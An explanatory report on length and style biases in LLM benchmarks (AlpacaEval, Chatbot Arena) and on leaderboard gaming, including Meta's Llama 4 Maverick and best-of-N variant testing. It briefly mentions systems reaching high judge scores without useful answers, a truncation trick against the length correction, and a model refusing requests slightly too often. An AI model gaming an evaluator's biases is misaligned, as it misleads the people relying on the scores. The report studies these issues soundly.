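The effect is easiest to see among models that differ only in their final training. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) trained the same open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with several variants of preference optimization, including one of their own.

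| Training method | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 1,683 | 42.5 | 48.1 |
| SimPO | 1,730 | 41.2 | 48.0 |
| KTO | 1,876 | 33.2 | 35.6 |
| IPO | 1,956 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 1,989 | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| CPO | 2,155 | 34.9 | 31.9 |
| DPO, three passes over the data | 2,284 | 43.9 | 43.7 |

Adjusting for length raised the scores of the two models with the shortest answers by 5 to 7 points, hardly changed the scores of models whose answers were close to the baseline's length, and lowered the scores of those with longer answers. DPO with three passes beat SimPO on the raw score but lost to it by more than 4 points on the adjusted score.

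A developer can therefore raise the adjusted score by making answers shorter, as long as the judge keeps choosing them as often. In another comparison, Zhao and colleagues added length normalization to DPO, a change to the training formula that discourages long answers. The average answer shrank from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. The raw win rate stayed at about 42%, while the length-controlled rate rose from 41.9% to 44.3%. Readers who want the same help in fewer words would consider this an improvement, but others might not.

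Average length alone doesn't determine how much length control changes a model's win rate, because the regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model. The GPT-4 version listed as "gpt4" averaged 1,365 characters per answer and Guanaco-7B averaged 1,364, but length control raised GPT-4's win rate by 14.6 points and left Guanaco-7B's at 2.9%. The judge nearly always preferred the baseline to Guanaco-7B, and the regression predicts that it would have done so at equal length.

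Because each model has its own length coefficient, the order of two models can depend on the length at which someone compares them. Suppose the invented model from earlier, with a model term of −0.6 and a length coefficient of 0.8, has a rival with −0.8 and 0.1. At the baseline's length, the first model has the higher win rate, 35% to 31%. If both wrote answers one standard deviation shorter, the rival would lead, 29% to 23%. A length-controlled ranking applies to answers of about 2,000 characters, so someone who mostly wants two-sentence answers might need a different ranking.

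*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) argues against using a reference answer of fixed length for every model. It proposes AdapAlpaca, which chooses a reference answer of similar length to the answer under test. The judge then compares two real answers at a length the tested model writes, so there is no need for a regression to estimate the result at another length. The paper divides what the judge rewards into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer, which depends on length. A prompt designed to increase information mass without reducing desirability raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.16%. On this view, longer answers win partly because they contain more information, and a correction should not simply remove that advantage.

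The baseline's strength matters as well as its length. The regression estimates each model's strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, so Dubois and colleagues can predict the leaderboard for any other baseline by subtracting that baseline's strength from each model's. This works only if preferences are transitive, meaning that a model that beats the baseline also beats everything the baseline beats. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cases on AlpacaEval in which the AI judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that rankings were highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results reduced the problem, but this requires far more judgments.

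A single baseline also separates models best when it is about as capable as they are, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). If nearly every verdict goes the same way, the verdicts provide little information about which of two models is better. The baseline would therefore have to change as models improve, but AlpacaEval has kept GPT-4 Turbo since January 2024.

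### Agreement with human voters

The strongest evidence for length control is that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues compared 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards. The rank correlation was 0.94 with raw win rates and 0.98 with length-controlled ones. This means a model's rank on the two leaderboards typically differed by almost four places before length control and about two after.

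This improvement is useful, but it could be due to chance. A bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies, gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

A high correlation across a wide range of models is also weak evidence that a benchmark ranks the top ones correctly. In April 2024, LMSYS repeated the comparison for 20 leading models, and the correlation for length-controlled AlpacaEval was 90.8%. MT-Bench reached 91.3%, even though it could barely tell many of these models apart. Rank correlation doesn't account for statistical uncertainty, so LMSYS proposed a stricter measure of agreement that uses only pairs of models that human votes clearly separate. A benchmark gains a point for confidently putting such a pair in the same order, loses one for confidently reversing it, and gets zero if it can't separate the two. Agreement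 was 26.1% for MT-Bench, 81.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval, and 89.1% for Arena-Hard, the benchmark LMSYS was introducing. The comparison left out AlpacaEval's raw win rates, so it doesn't show whether length control helped among the leading models.

The Chatbot Arena ranking that Dubois and colleagues used as their standard wasn't corrected for style either. LMSYS (2024) introduced style control five months later, on 28 August 2024. Its voters may also have preferred long or neatly formatted answers, which would have affected the ranking. If the voters had valued length as much as the AI judge did, removing the effect of length from the judge's verdicts should have made the two rankings less alike. They became more alike, which suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did. The adjusted score may still reflect style, because the judge and the voters may share a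 preference for certain formatting.

Earlier data had shown that people chose longer answers almost as often as the GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval's first version. AlpacaEval's designers had collected ratings from 16 crowd workers, according to the documentation on PyPI. When two answers differed in length by more than 30 characters, the crowd workers chose the longer one 64% of the time, and the judge did so 68% of the time. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of crowd workers in 62.2% of pairs, nearly as often as a single crowd worker agreed with the majority of the others (65.7%).

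Yet the same rule was poor at ranking models. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from the crowd workers' ratings, although that figure comes from just nine models. The designers suspected that the way they collected the ratings, rather than a true human bias, caused the workers' preference for length. Paid raters have less reason to care whether an answer is useful than people who asked the question themselves.

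### Other corrections, and a trick with short answers

Users of AlpacaEval had suggested other corrections for length, and Dubois and colleagues tested two of them.

The length-balanced win rate averages a model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate on those where it wrote less. Suppose a model writes more on 700 instructions and wins 55% of them, and writes less on 105 and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is about 52%, and its length-balanced win rate is 42.5%. The metric's weakness is that both groups count equally regardless of size, so if a model wrote less than the baseline on only ten instructions, those ten would determine half its score.

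The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. It is simple and worked surprisingly well, but the result generally lacks the properties that make a win rate easy to interpret, such as the two models' scores adding up to 100%.

| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across the three prompts | Points gained through truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
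| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

The last column comes from an attempt to game the corrections. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriately low because most of the answers were useless. But all the very short answers lost and all the answers of normal length won, so a regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a very high win rate at equal length. Without any safeguard, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

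The safeguard is regularization, a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ. With it, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and to length only for what remains. The truncated answers then scored 12.2%, still more than three times their raw score, while the scores of ordinary models hardly changed. A developer would gain nothing from this trick, because every version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard scored at least 30% with its answers intact. The general danger is that if a model's bad answers happen to be its short ones, the correction attributes some of their badness to length.

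Length-controlled AlpacaEval had the highest correlation and the smallest spread across prompts, and length normalization was better only at resisting truncation. But the correlation was only 0.02 higher with length control than with normalization, and even the 0.04 advantage over raw win rates was not enough to rule out chance. The better reasons for choosing length control are that it keeps the properties of a win rate and estimates a clearly defined quantity.

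### AlpacaEval since 2024

The official leaderboard has not changed since 27 December 2024 and lists none of the frontier models of 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, current as of October 2026. The code still receives small updates, and since August 2025 users have been able to choose GPT-4.1 as the judge, but scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones. Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto and Arena better-maintained alternatives.

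Length control may leave other judge biases uncorrected, as one of the highest entries on the final leaderboard illustrates. The entry, gemma-2-9b-it-WPO-HB, is a preference-tuned version of an open Google model with nine billion parameters. It has a raw win rate of 77.8% and a length-controlled one of 76.7%. GPT-4o, a far larger model and OpenAI's flagship at the time, had 51.3% and 57.5% in July 2024. The Gemma entry is a community submission, so AlpacaEval's maintainers may never have checked it. If its score is correct, length can't be the explanation, since controlling for it removed only about one point. The small model may really have given better answers to AlpacaEval's fairly simple instructions, or training may have given its answers other features that the judge rates highly.

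Researchers have also used the adjusted score to guide training. Zhao and colleagues tuned their method on AlpacaEval and then reported a length-controlled win rate of 51.7% for a model with eight billion parameters, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 50%. A second AI judge, Llama-3-70B, also preferred their model to the alternatives. But they tested on no other benchmark, and both judges may favor the same kind of presentation. Later work found that a system could reach a high length-controlled win rate without giving useful answers.

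AlpacaEval's PyPI page warns that nobody should use the benchmark to decide whether a model is ready for release, and that AI judges tend to give style more weight than factual accuracy and like lists and answers resembling their own. Length control corrects for none of these preferences. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could do so with an extra term for each feature, such as the number of lists in an answer.

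## Style control in rankings based on human votes

In August 2024, LMSYS began controlling for style on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the responses. It had to explain why voters had ranked GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July, surprisingly high, among the top three.

### What voters saw in GPT-4o-mini

LMSYS published a sample of GPT-4o-mini's battles to show why it had done so well. Nathan Lambert read through them, especially those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote in a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. He concludes that the ranking was most closely related to style and to how readily models complied with requests, and that it couldn't show which model was best at the hardest tasks.

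This is one reader's impression of a sample, but it suggests two reasons for GPT-4o-mini's success. Voters may have liked its lists, in which case correcting for lists should lower its rank. Or Claude may have lost because it refused to help, which is a difference in content.

### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang explain how they corrected for style. An ordinary Bradley-Terry regression has one column for each model. For each vote, the column for the model on the left contains 1, the column for the model on the right contains −1, and the rest contain 0. Style control adds four more columns, for the differences between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold type. The log-odds that model A beats model B become

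log-odds = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁ · z_length + γ₂ · z_lists + γ₃ · z_headers + γ₄ · z_bold

Here s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, each z is a difference in style, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The regression estimates the strengths and the four coefficients together. In effect, length gets its own rating, which is added to the strength of whichever model wrote more.

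The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because the same models are compared on many prompts, and their differences in style vary from prompt to prompt. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, which predict the result when all four style differences are zero.

Each difference is relative to the size of the two answers:

z = normalize[(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)]

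LMSYS explains the division with an example. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens are about the same length, but an answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, though both pairs differ by 20 tokens. Before normalization, the formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two gaps as equal because it uses the absolute difference. A relative measure suits a site where prompts call for answers of very different lengths, from the name of a capital city to a business plan.

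Style control also uses the same four coefficients for every model, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each. When two answers have the same style, the style terms are zero whether both are short or both are long, so the order of the two models stays the same. But the regression applies the same average discount to a model that adds worked examples as to one that adds padding. If voters like the worked examples more than extra length in general, the regression counts the difference as part of that model's strength.

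### How much length and formatting counted

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with the three markdown features alone, and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The post doesn't define the normalization, but the usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers. On that assumption, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer would gain the equivalent of about 43 rating points, and would win about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. One unit more of lists would add 5 points, and one unit more of lists, headers and bold type together would add 13.

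Suppose one model leads another by 30 points in the raw ranking, and its answers have similar formatting but are typically one unit longer. After style control, it would trail by about 13 points. A small preference among voters can therefore reverse the order of two models with close scores.

The markdown coefficients are larger when the regression leaves out length. Longer answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold type, so without a length column the regression attributes to those features some of the votes that length would otherwise explain. Including length lowers the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Adding the three markdown columns lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249. LMSYS concludes that length was the dominant style factor and that the markdown effects were secondary.

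These figures suggest that bold type influenced voters far less than it influenced GPT-4 Turbo when it compared otherwise identical answers, but the two results aren't measured on the same scale. Real votes vary for many reasons that the regression leaves out, which tends to shrink its coefficients. Voters who saw two answers that differed only in bold type might show a stronger preference than 0.019 implies. The coefficients are also averages over all prompts, so a preference for headers in technical answers could cancel out a dislike of them in casual conversation.

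### Which models moved

The next table shows some of the rank changes on the overall leaderboard. Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them, and five models were tied for sixth in the raw ranking.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
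| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024 preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The clearest rank reversals involve Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time. In the raw ranking, it ranked ten places below both GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI. With all four features controlled, it ranked one place above GPT-4o-mini and eight above Grok-2-mini.

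A feature with a small coefficient can still change a model's rank a lot if the model uses it much more or less than its rivals do. GPT-4o-mini fell two places after controlling for length alone and five after controlling for markdown alone, which fits Lambert's description of its lists. Claude 3 Opus rose two places with the length control and eight with the markdown control. However, part of the markdown effect may be due to length, since the markdown coefficients are larger when length is not controlled for.

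ChatGPT-4o-latest, the GPT-4o model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, was first in every version of the ranking, and two experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro models remained second. So not every leader owed its position to the features that LMSYS measured. Style may still have raised ChatGPT-4o-latest's score, because a model can lose much of its lead and remain first.

LMSYS says in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose substantially, but its overall rank was sixth before and after style control. Three of the four models it had been tied with fell, so it improved relative to them. LMSYS's table doesn't show how many points Grok-2-mini lost when it fell twelve places.

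### Hard prompts

Lambert had suggested relying more on the site's harder categories, though he suspected that some of their prompts only looked hard. In LMSYS's "Hard Prompts" category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second even without style control, compared with sixth overall. But GPT-4o-mini ranked fourth and Grok-2-mini fifth, both slightly higher than on the overall leaderboard, so harder questions alone didn't remove the two small models' advantage.

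With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh on hard prompts and Grok-2-mini from fifth to thirteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from fourteenth to seventh, and Llama 3.1 405B from fourth to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with ChatGPT-4o-latest and an experimental Gemini model.

### Refusals and step-by-step answers

Style control has no variable for refusals, so it can treat a refusal as a short, plain answer. Suppose Claude declines a request in 30 tokens and GPT-4o-mini answers it in 400 tokens with two lists. GPT-4o-mini wins because it helped, but the regression counts this as a vote for the longer, more heavily formatted answer. The relative length difference is 0.86, close to the maximum of 1.

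Many such votes would raise the length coefficient. They would also restore some of the points Claude had lost, because the regression would attribute part of those losses to brevity. Some of Claude's rise may therefore have come from a smaller penalty for its refusals. If Claude refused only slightly too often, as Lambert thought, the effect was probably modest.

LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible extra feature but didn't include them in its first version of style control. Including them would make the adjusted score an estimate of how often Claude would win if it refused no more often than its opponent. That estimate would be of little use to people whose requests Claude refuses.

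In another example of a confounder from LMSYS, a model that works through a reasoning question step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. If voters are rewarding the correct result, style control lowers that model's score too much.

A randomized trial could settle much of this. If the site randomly chose which answers to shorten or strip of formatting, the style voters saw would no longer be related to the original answer's quality. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials, but its next extension of the method still used ordinary votes.

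### Emoji and tone

By early 2025, the newest models on the site were writing more emotionally. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April, added emoji count and the tone of each model's replies to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to ignore the user's messages and assign the tone to one of five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive".

| Feature | Coefficient with formatting and length | Coefficient without them |
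|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |

Length was still by far the largest factor, with almost the same coefficient as eight months earlier. Positive answers did better than neutral ones, and the difference remained after the regression controlled for length and formatting.

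Emoji made almost no difference once tone was included. This fits the earlier finding that human voters, unlike GPT-4, didn't prefer answers with more emoji. But the tone category may already capture some of the effect of emoji. LMArena's example of a very positive answer is full of emoji, so Gemini may well have treated them as a sign of enthusiasm.

When LMArena compared tones directly, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wanted a harsh reply. These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the strongest models also wrote the most cheerful answers, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone.

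Tone can also be confounded with accuracy. LMArena's example of a negative answer responds to a riddle about a girl named Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The model scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then says she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter could have rejected that answer for its rudeness or its arithmetic, and the regression has no variable for whether the arithmetic is correct.

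The full set of controls lowered Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, which LMArena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose. Grok-3 fell even without controls for tone. In an early 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, Grok-3-Preview was joint first in the raw ranking and third with style control.

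### Arena's current rankings

Style control started as an alternative view of the leaderboard and probably became the default for text in 2025, though the exact date is unclear. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry the default for its Search leaderboard on 26 August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in chat. This exception implies that style control was already standard elsewhere. By December, the raw text ranking was on a separate page, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), with "no style control" in its address.

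In April 2026, Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, so rankings with and without style control can be compared at any date for text, vision, search and documents. Its leaderboards for images, video and web development have only one version.

Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The ranking appears to be adjusted for style, because several older models are in nearly the order that style control gave them in 2024. Claude 3 Opus is 268th, ahead of GPT-4o-mini at 277th and Grok-2-mini at 287th. The raw 2024 ranking put both small models well above Claude 3 Opus. Newer votes and the rules Arena adopted in 2025 for filtering and weighting votes could also have contributed to the change.

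Style could easily decide the order at the top of that leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1,527 points and Muse Spark 1.2 is fifteenth with 1,493, a gap of 34 points. By the formula, voters would choose the first over the fifteenth about 55% of the time. In 2024, one unit of extra length added about 43 points, and the 2025 coefficient gives 41. If voters still favor length as much, a model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals' could gain more than 34 points from length in a raw ranking.

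Arena now uses the same kind of regression to correct for things other than style. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Users in these battles tended to favour the model on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a column to the regression for each bias.

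The correction for position is easier to defend than the correction for length. Appearing on the left can't make an answer more useful, so a vote won that way is an error, but a longer answer may have won because it contained something the voter needed.

### Checking facts instead of style

In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy by checking answers directly for errors. Arena argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, since a chat model has to communicate well, and that the greater concern is style that hides an answer's errors.

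A program extracts the checkable claims from both answers in a battle, and AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger difference counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the result is a tie when those claims are true overall and a loss for that answer when they are false. The final score gives 25% weight to these results and 75% to the human votes.

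This method treats long answers differently than style control does. Extra claims don't lower an answer's average if they are as reliable as the rest, but doubtful details added to make it look thorough do. Arena checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and judged 87% of them true.

Factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with human preference. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy received more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models gained or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. In 2024, style control had helped Claude models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the corrections were applied to different generations of models, but they show that a model family can benefit from one correction and lose from the other.

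Arena itself chose the 25% weight, and the ranking depends on AI agents checking claims correctly. The checks also cover only claims that can be verified on the web. A poem or a piece of personal advice may contain no such claims, so voters' preferences about presentation matter as much as before on those prompts.

### When a model casts the votes

The style-control regression needs only the winner of each comparison and the style features of the two answers. A benchmark such as Arena-Hard-Auto can therefore apply it to an AI judge's verdicts, but it has to estimate new coefficients, because those from human votes would be too small for a judge that strongly prefers bold type. Controlling for four style features would also leave other biases in place. For example, Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

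On 30 July, Arena (2026) launched AutoEval, which adds automated votes to its leaderboard so that new models get a score before enough people have voted on them. According to Arena's *autoeval scores*, AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from the site. The new model answers real prompts on which another model has already competed. The reward model scores both answers, and AutoEval converts the difference into a probability that the new model wins. Arena then combines these estimated votes with the human votes on other models.

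Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained only on earlier data. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. AutoEval identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart. Neighbouring models in the top fifteen are usually closer than that, so an early score can place a new model in roughly the right part of the leaderboard but can't determine its exact rank.

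Arena says that AutoEval scores use exactly the same ranking method as human votes. That should include style control wherever the leaderboard uses it, although Arena's account of AutoEval doesn't mention it. Style control would be needed because a reward model trained to predict votes learns voters' preferences, including their preference for length.

Even then, the correction might not fit the reward model exactly. Most of the votes in the regression come from people, so the style coefficients mainly describe human preferences. If the reward model gave length more weight than people do, the regression would remove too little of the effect of length, and a new model with long answers would start with too high a score. Arena labels the early scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted.

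## Models tuned to win comparisons

A model that loses places under style control had been gaining from its style, but its developer may not have intended that. Suppose a company wants its model to explain recipes clearly, and its raters keep choosing answers with numbered steps. The model will do well with Arena's voters and lose points under style control. So will a model whose developers studied Arena's votes and added numbered steps to win more of them. The two models would look alike in the rankings with and without style control, so any evidence of exploitation has to come from how the developers built and chose the model.

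A model can pick up a rewarded style in at least three ways. One is ordinary preference training, as with the company whose raters liked numbered steps. Another is selection, in which the developer makes several variants with different training data or settings, tests them all on the leaderboard, and publishes the one with the highest score. Developers can also train on data from the leaderboard itself, which teaches the model what the leaderboard's users ask and which answers they like. A company may use all three methods at once.

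### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes it as a model with 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time. Meta's launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

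Testers soon reported that the model they were using behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In the statement Willison reproduces, LMArena said Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and promised to add the released version to the leaderboard.

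The experimental version ranked second without style control and fifth with it. On 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd, though The Decoder doesn't say whether that rank included style control. Dwarkesh Patel later put it at 35th in an interview with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. It may have dropped because newer models had entered above it.

With style control, the experimental version scored 1,307 points, 110 fewer than Meta had advertised. That difference doesn't measure how much its style helped, because style control re-estimates every model's score and only the gaps between models matter.

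Style control moved the experimental version by three places, but the two versions were about thirty places apart. If they had differed only in length and markdown, controlling for those features should have brought them much closer together. Tone could explain part of the remaining gap, since the experimental version also dropped in Arena's *Sentiment Control* analysis, which added tone and emoji to the controls. The regression discounts the average effect of formatting, and voters may have liked Meta's formatting more than average. The chat tuning may also have made the answers more useful. Outsiders couldn't settle this by running the experimental version on ground-truth benchmarks, because Meta hadn't released it.

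The released version did much better on standardized tests than with voters. On Artificial Analysis's index of seven tests, it scored 49 points (50 after a correction to the scoring), about level with GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its rank of 32nd on a chat leaderboard was therefore a poor guide to how well it would answer questions with known answers.

Meta's first explanation was ambiguous about intent. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a spokesperson who called the experimental model "a chat-optimised version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena". The high score could therefore have been a side effect of making a good chat model. Zuckerberg was more direct in Patel's interview, *Mark Zuckerberg*, where he said that it was "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" that could be "way at the top",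 and that the released version had no such tuning.

He also said that optimizing too much for such benchmarks had led Meta "astray", because it hadn't produced the best product or the most use within Meta's own assistant. He had a reason to play down a leaderboard on which his released model ranked low, but if he was right, Arena's voters were a poor guide to what Meta's users wanted.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was harsher in the Financial Times at the start of January 2026, calling the results "fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had picked a different model for each benchmark to get higher scores. He may have been speaking second-hand, since according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first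 Llama. His remarks fit the use of a special chat version for LMArena, but they don't support the separate accusation that Meta had trained on test questions, which its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had denied in April 2025.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta used the customized version's score to promote a different model.

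Arena's current rules would have applied to Meta's switch between versions. Under the policy that Arena (2026) last updated on 30 April, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can be evaluated again. The company must also make the model public within two weeks of the score's release. Another version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 30 days of access. A company can still comply with these rules while tuning its public model to please voters.

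### Private testing

Meta had tried many other versions before the launch. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. These counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its maker. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

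They suspect that the practice was older. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models in one week, but it could easily be testing several variants at once.

LMArena didn't deny allowing private testing, and its *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the organisers disputed that the policy was secret or favoured large companies. They had published it on 1 March 2024, and any provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Large labs submitted more because they developed more. Since January 2025, LMArena had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models, including vision models, which LMArena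 said was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs. They say they learned only through discussions with the organisers, which began in November 2024, that some companies were testing multiple variants. The two accounts are compatible, because a policy that is formally open to everyone can still mainly help the companies that know how to use it. LMArena agreed to state the permission explicitly, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now says that all providers may test multiple variants before release.

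### Luck in the best of N

Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten variants, each exactly as strong as its average opponent, and each receives 2,000 votes. The standard error of each win rate is √(0.25 / 2,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so a score will typically miss its true value by about 8 points in one direction or the other. The expected score of the best variant is

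true score + c × standard error,

where c is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants, c is 1.54. The company can expect to gain 12 points by publishing the highest score, although it has improved nothing.

| Variants tested | c | Inflation with 500 votes each | With 2,000 votes | With 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
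| 5 | 1.16 | 18 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 31 | 16 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 35 | 17 | 14 |

Twelve points can matter near the top of a leaderboard. In the sample ranking from 2025 described earlier, only 18 points separated the fourth model from the tenth.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger effects from their own simulation. In a summary of their findings, ten variants add about 100 points, but in the detailed account, twenty add about 50. More variants should add more, so the two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. LMArena objected that the size of the effect depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14 for that case, but it ignores ties. Counting them would make the scores steadier and the gain smaller, so LMArena's estimate is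 plausible for equally good variants.

The inflation also shrinks as new votes arrive. If the chosen variant started with 2,000 votes and a 12-point gain from luck, another 2,000 votes would reduce the gain to about 6 points, and 18,000 would reduce it to about 1. LMArena is right that enough fresh votes remove this bias, but it had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing, so the inflation could be at its largest on launch day. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

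Style control can't remove this inflation. The regression that LMSYS introduced subtracts the part of a score associated with length and markdown. If all ten variants write in the same style, the luckiest has no extra length or formatting to subtract, so its lucky wins count as strength in both the raw and the adjusted rankings.

To see how the same model could receive different scores, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was noise because the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, but a company can still use this noise to raise its reported score by publishing only the higher result.

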